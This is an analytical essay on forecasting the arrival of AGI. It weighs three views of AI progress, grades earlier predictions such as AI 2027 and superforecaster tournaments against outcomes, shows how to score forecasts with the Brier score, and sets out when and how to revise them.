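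Compute could become more decisive too. It has been a poor predictor among the leading companies partly because good research ideas were scarce, and a rival with better ideas could win with fewer chips. If AI systems supply the ideas, the company with the most chips would have an advantage because it could run the most automated researchers. This is probably the best argument for the crowd's preference for Alphabet. A lead can also bring in money to buy chips. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's share listing on 19 November raised more money than any other in history.

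Leads may also stay short because staff can leave with what they know, governments can force a company to share or stop, and the feedback loop may be too weak to sustain itself. Metaculus users gave only a 5% chance that an AI company would dominate the economy five years after AGI.

A forecaster can make the question precise by asking whether a second organisation will have a system that passes the same AGI test within twelve months of the first. Suppose the chance is 90% if feedback from automated research is weak and 50% if it is strong, and the chance of strong feedback is 40%. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%. These inputs are guesses, but someone who expects a single lasting winner has to choose quite different ones.

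### States and newcomers

In July 2026, Metaculus users gave an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI would belong to a for-profit corporation, leaving 13% for governments, universities and non-profits. Governments had a 9% chance in the Manifold market. Universities, independent researchers and non-profits together had less than 1%, presumably because they can't afford the compute.

A government could build on existing work by taking over a company, merging several or paying one to work in secret. The forecaster would then need a rule for who gets the credit. Under the rewritten claim, credit goes to the organisation that trained the final model, which would still work if people could find out which organisation that was. Forecasters relying on public evidence are most likely to identify the wrong organisation when the winner is a secret state project.

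Newcomers matter more in longer forecasts. Someone making a ten-to-fifteen-year forecast in December 2011 could not have named OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither existed. Those two companies have led the ECI on 96% of days since March 2023. If there is a 5% chance each year that an organisation outside today's leading group displaces the one that would otherwise be first, the chance that a newcomer has done so is 14% after three years and 47% after twelve and a half years, the middle of the ten-to-fifteen-year range.

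## Combining the evidence, scoring the forecast and revising it

The methods so far give dates from 2027 to the end of the century, so anyone who wants a single forecast has to decide how much to trust each method. One way is to check whose earlier predictions came true. This is now possible for many forecasts of smaller steps, whose dates have passed, but not for forecasts of AGI itself, which hasn't arrived.

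### Most forecasters expected too little

In October 2026 Todd compared eighteen months of AI progress with what several groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

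He also scored his own five formal forecasts. Three fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He attributes his errors mainly to often guessing halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, and it did.

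The biggest miss came from the researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems 21 months later. Portfolio reports that the same survey's median date for HLMI was 2042, so researchers expected machines to do every human task twelve years before solving such a problem. This suggests that the survey's dates are rough impressions, although they don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could equal human mathematicians and still fail at problems that have defeated all of them.

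Other groups expected the mathematics sooner. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Only 17 people contributed to the forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which had a median date of December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could stay open for years despite the results of autumn 2026.

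Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress on tests for longer than Todd's eighteen months. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine learning researchers had improved.

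A larger tournament began in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had resolved. On four questions about AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. But superforecasters don't expect too little of every technology, since both groups expected too much of climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

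Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the program.

### Some forecasts ran too fast

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is an aggressive forecast that is well suited to testing because it contains many specific numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

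The scenario put superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 33 months become 51 and the date moves to mid-2029. At 90%, they become 37 and the date moves to spring 2028. But the percentage depends on how the graders average. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own work, got 58–66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% across individual predictions.

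Predictions about jobs and code have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted one as correct. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of US radiologists instead grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.
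- Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Five is a tiny sample, and the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably worse than average. The site also counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as slightly too optimistic. This difference in scoring explains much of the difference between their verdicts on company leaders.

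The table compares some forecasts with what happened. Three rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey. The AI Digest promoted the survey on X and in its newsletter, and many of the respondents were early in AI careers. Another row, about a set of hard programming problems, comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

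| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert: 14% on the hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters in 2022: 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did | Gold-medal level in July 2025 | Too slow |
| The AI Digest's 421 forecasters: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
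| The same people: 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | Slightly too fast |
| The same people: 2% of Americans call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.6% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |

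(The first row looks more dramatic than it is. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means that the model solved five.)

No group has forecast nearly well enough to be trusted alone. For the next year or two, a forecaster should probably extend the recent trend and depart from it only for a stated reason. Forecasters should also correct the dates that company leaders give. If Todd's rule also held for longer waits, which nobody has tested, Hassabis's "two to three years" would mean two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035.

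### Why eighteen months reveal little about fifteen years

People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest's survey, forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance. Some people who expect AGI late predict the same scores as everyone else but think scores are weak evidence of how close AGI is.

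Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100. That result is about risks rather than dates, but it is one of the few direct tests of whether short-term forecasting skill can help us decide whose long-term forecasts to believe.

The successes of the past eighteen months are also fewer than they look. Todd's errors on different tests came largely from expecting the faster trend to fade. Someone who expected it to last would have been right about many tests at once, which should count as roughly one good judgement rather than a dozen.

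Suppose a forecaster thinks two theories are equally likely, one that AI will soon automate its own research and the other that AGI needs an idea nobody has had. If recent progress had a 60% chance of happening under the first theory and a 30% chance under the second, the evidence doubles the odds in favour of the first, from even to two to one. The second theory still has a one-in-three chance of being true. Fast progress on tests doesn't rule it out, because AI could keep improving for years before the lack of that idea held it back.

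### Building one forecast

The forecast below combines three views of when AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, will arrive. All the numbers are illustrative, and the same arithmetic would work with other reasonable choices.

| View | Weight | AGI by the end of 2031 | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development and the feedback is strong | 40% | 80% | 92% | 95% |
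| Ability on real work grows, but more slowly than test scores | 30% | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| AGI needs a new idea | 30% | 8% | 20% | 35% |
| **All three combined** | 100% | **45%** | **61%** | **73%** |

Each combined figure is the weighted average of the views' probabilities. For 2036, this is 0.4 × 92% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 60.8%.

The fast-feedback view gets the largest weight because most of the recent forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, and METR found signs that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It gets less than half of the total weight because that evidence comes mostly from one company and AI does worse on real work than on tests. In the third view, the yearly chance of AGI starts below 2% and rises to about 4% as more people and more capable AI systems look for the missing idea.

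A straight line between the 2031 and 2036 figures reaches 50% in mid-2033, which is the median date for AGI. If broad effects on society follow five years later, their median date is mid-2038, between eleven and twelve years after December 2026. This falls within the common estimate of "ten to fifteen years", although none of the three views was chosen to produce that result.

However, the forecast gives broad effects only a 16% chance of arriving between 2037 and 2041, because that would require AGI to arrive between 2032 and 2036. They have a 45% chance of arriving earlier and a 39% chance of arriving later or never. If the everyday claim means that both the breakthrough and its effects fall in that window, it is practically impossible, because the forecast assumes a fixed five-year delay between them and the window is only five years long.

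Specifying which company will be first lowers the probability again. If a company has a 30% chance of being first, regardless of when AGI arrives, its chance of building AGI first by the end of 2041 is 0.3 × 73%, or 22%. The chance that AGI's broad effects have also arrived by then is 0.3 × 61%, or 18%. The chance within the window alone is about 5%.

The company's chance can differ between views. A company with many recent records might have a 40% chance if feedback is strong and 25% otherwise, which raises the 18% to 21%. A company whose main advantage is money might have a 20% chance if feedback is strong and 40% otherwise, which lowers the 18% to 17%.

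Anyone relying on these numbers should first check them against the calendar-year base rate, which gave AGI about a 3% chance of arriving before 2037. To get from 3% to 61%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about fifty times as likely if AGI arrives before 2037 as if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the evidence is only ten times as likely should end up at about 24%, and so should lower either the weight on the first view or that view's probabilities.

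The other check is for unstated conditions. All three views assume that nobody deliberately slows AI much. If there is a 10% chance of a strictly enforced slowdown, and such a slowdown would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to 10%, the combined figure for 2036 falls from 61% to 56%.

### Which guess matters most

The next table changes only the weights. The last two columns keep the five-year delay, and the final one keeps the company's 30%.

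| Weights: fast feedback / slower growth / new idea | AGI before 2037 | AGI 2037–2041 | Median date for AGI | Median date for broad effects | Named company, with effects by 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 61% | 12% | Mid-2033 | Mid-2038 | 18% |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 71% | 9% | Mid-2031 | Mid-2036 | 21% |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 58% | 16% | Late 2034 | Late 2039 | 18% |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 42% | 14% | Late 2039 | Late 2044 | 13% |

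The forecast date of AGI is most sensitive to the weight on a missing idea. Moving 40 points from fast feedback to slower growth delays the median by about three and a half years (second and third rows), while moving them to a missing idea delays it by more than eight years.

Changing only the delay gives this (some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding):

| Delay between AGI and broad effects | Median date for effects | Effects before 2037 | 2037–2041 | Later or never |
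|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Mid-2035 | 54% | 13% | 32% |
| 5 years | Mid-2038 | 45% | 16% | 39% |
| 10 years | Mid-2043 | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| 20 years | Mid-2053 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Uncertain: 25% chance of 2 years, 35% of 5, 25% of 10 and 15% of 20 | About the start of 2042 | 29% | 20% | 51% |

The ten-to-fifteen-year window is most likely in the row with a ten-year delay, even though that row's median date falls outside that window. Someone who expects AGI within five years and slow adoption afterwards therefore has better reason to forecast "ten to fifteen years" than someone who expects AGI in the late 2030s.

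The last row is the most realistic because it allows for uncertainty about the delay. Its median delay is still five years, but the median date for effects moves from mid-2038 to about the start of 2042, because the delay could be fifteen years longer than the median but at most five years shorter. Adding a typical delay to a typical AGI date will therefore usually give an answer that is too early.

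The delay therefore matters most for a claim about society, while the chance of being first matters most for a claim about a particular company. Halving that chance from 30% to 15% lowers the probability of the company claim from 18% to 9%, a bigger drop than any change of weights in the first table causes.

### Scoring with the Brier score

Forecasters need a score that takes the probability into account, because a forecast of 61% can't be simply right or wrong. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

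Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, so their score on that question is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95. The experts gave it 8.6%, which scores 0.84. Both scores are very bad, but a single question is weak evidence, since events with a true chance of 2% happen one time in fifty. Forecasters therefore average their scores over many questions.

Exaggeration makes your average score worse. Suppose you believe, correctly, that an event has a 70% chance of happening. If you forecast 70%, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If you say 90% to sound decisive, your expected score rises to 0.25, the same as that of someone who knows nothing and says 50%.

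A forecaster can score a forecast of a date by turning it into a yes-or-no question for each year, such as whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2027. If the probability rises in a straight line from zero at the end of 2026, the combined forecast gives AGI a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 18% by the end of 2028, 27% by 2029, 36% by 2030 and 45% by 2031. Each probability gets a Brier score when its year ends. The five scores are closely related, because one early or late arrival affects several of them.

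Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which can show who forecasts well sooner than waiting for AGI would. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes an ongoing test of human and AI forecasters with questions that resolve in anything from a week to ten years. Questions with short horizons resolve first, so a good early ranking on any such test mostly reflects skill at those questions.

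The most useful milestones are those for which the competing views imply different outcomes. If all three views imply a record score on next year's mathematics test, the result can't help a forecaster choose between them.

### When to revise, and by how much

A forecaster who decides in advance what would change the forecast is less likely to explain away evidence against it. The table lists evidence to check, most of it from earlier sections.

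| When | What to check | How to revise |
|---|---|---|
| After each new flagship model | Success rates on real work inside AI companies | If the 80% task time horizon doubles every four or five months, move weight from slower growth to fast feedback; if it takes a year or more, do the reverse |
| October 2027 | Scores of Anthropic's released models | If they are back on the old trend, move weight away from fast feedback |
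| Every December | Whether AI systems keep learning on a job that lasts for months | If there is still no progress, move weight to a missing idea |
| Every December | Hiring for jobs that people can do entirely from home | If AI can do such a job and hiring falls within two years, shorten the delay; if hiring holds up for five, lengthen it |
| End of 2028 | Whether an automated coder exists | See the calculation below |
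| End of 2030 | Growth in the largest training runs | If training runs and test scores slow together, lower the chances of AGI in the 2030s |
| Immediately | A binding limit on training, with inspections, in the United States and China | Recalculate with a much higher chance of a slowdown |

Sarma and colleagues suggest two further triggers for anyone planning around a late date: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first is useful only if it specifies a success rate. If GPT-6 Astra did complete half of week-long tasks in September 2026, and task length doubles every four months, a successor will complete half of two-week tasks by January 2027. An AI that completes 99% of two-week tasks could still be years away.

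They also warn against treating such thresholds as automatic "trip wires" for policy, because AI has already passed several that once seemed remarkable, and people still argued about what that meant. Such disagreement is less of a problem for a forecaster, who only has to recalculate a probability.

To see how a revision works, suppose the fast-feedback view gives an automated coder a 60% chance of existing by the end of 2028, the slower-growth view 15% and the new-idea view 10%. If it doesn't exist by then:

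1. Multiply each view's weight by the chance it gave to what happened. This gives 0.4 × 40% = 0.16, 0.3 × 85% = 0.255 and 0.3 × 90% = 0.27.
2. Divide each result by their total, 0.685. The new weights are about 23%, 37% and 39%.
3. Combine the views again with these weights. The median date for AGI moves from mid-2033 to mid-2036.

If an automated coder does exist, the weight on fast feedback rises to 76% and the median moves to about 2030. (Both results are rough, because they leave each view's own dates unchanged.)

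If 2031 ends without AGI, the same method lowers the weight on fast feedback from 40% to about 15%, raises the weight on a missing idea to 50%, and moves the median date to the end of 2041. A forecaster who said "six or seven years" in December 2026 would then say "ten years" in December 2031, without having changed any assumptions. Readers could distinguish this from the habit of always putting AGI a decade away only by checking the probabilities the forecaster wrote down in 2026.

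Revisions should go in both directions over time. Sarma and colleagues consider it healthy that Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025, and by August 2026 his date for an automated coder was moving earlier again. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve at the end of the decade and will provide more evidence about whom to trust. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

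### Common errors

- **Double counting correlated sources.** METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 and the blog posts that discuss both rest largely on the same data. Suppose a forecaster starts at 30% and reads three sources, each of which seems to make early AGI three times as likely relative to late AGI. Treating them as independent raises the probability to 92%. If they all repeat one piece of evidence, the right answer is 56%. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so even people who work separately can make the same mistake.
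- **Reporting only the median.** The combined forecast's median date for AGI is 2033, but 2033 isn't an especially likely year. Each year from 2027 to 2031 has about a 9% chance, and each year from 2032 to 2036 only about 3%. Somebody who heard "2033" and planned for the early 2030s would be unprepared for the 45% chance that AGI comes by 2031 and the 27% chance that it hasn't come by the end of 2041.
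- **Moving the definition.** As AI improves, a forecaster can avoid a miss by deciding that AGI now means something harder, or claim a hit by deciding that it means something easier. The Millennium problems show how much room there is. A person who predicted in 2024 that AI would solve one by 2027 could claim success because OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and a critic could reply that nobody had formally validated it yet. A better definition should become a new question with its own forecast, while the old question keeps its original wording until somebody scores it.
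- **Counting the delay twice.** Some forecast dates already include adoption, such as Astral Codex Ten's date for when AI will actually do most knowledge work. Adding five years of delay to such a date would count part of the wait twice.
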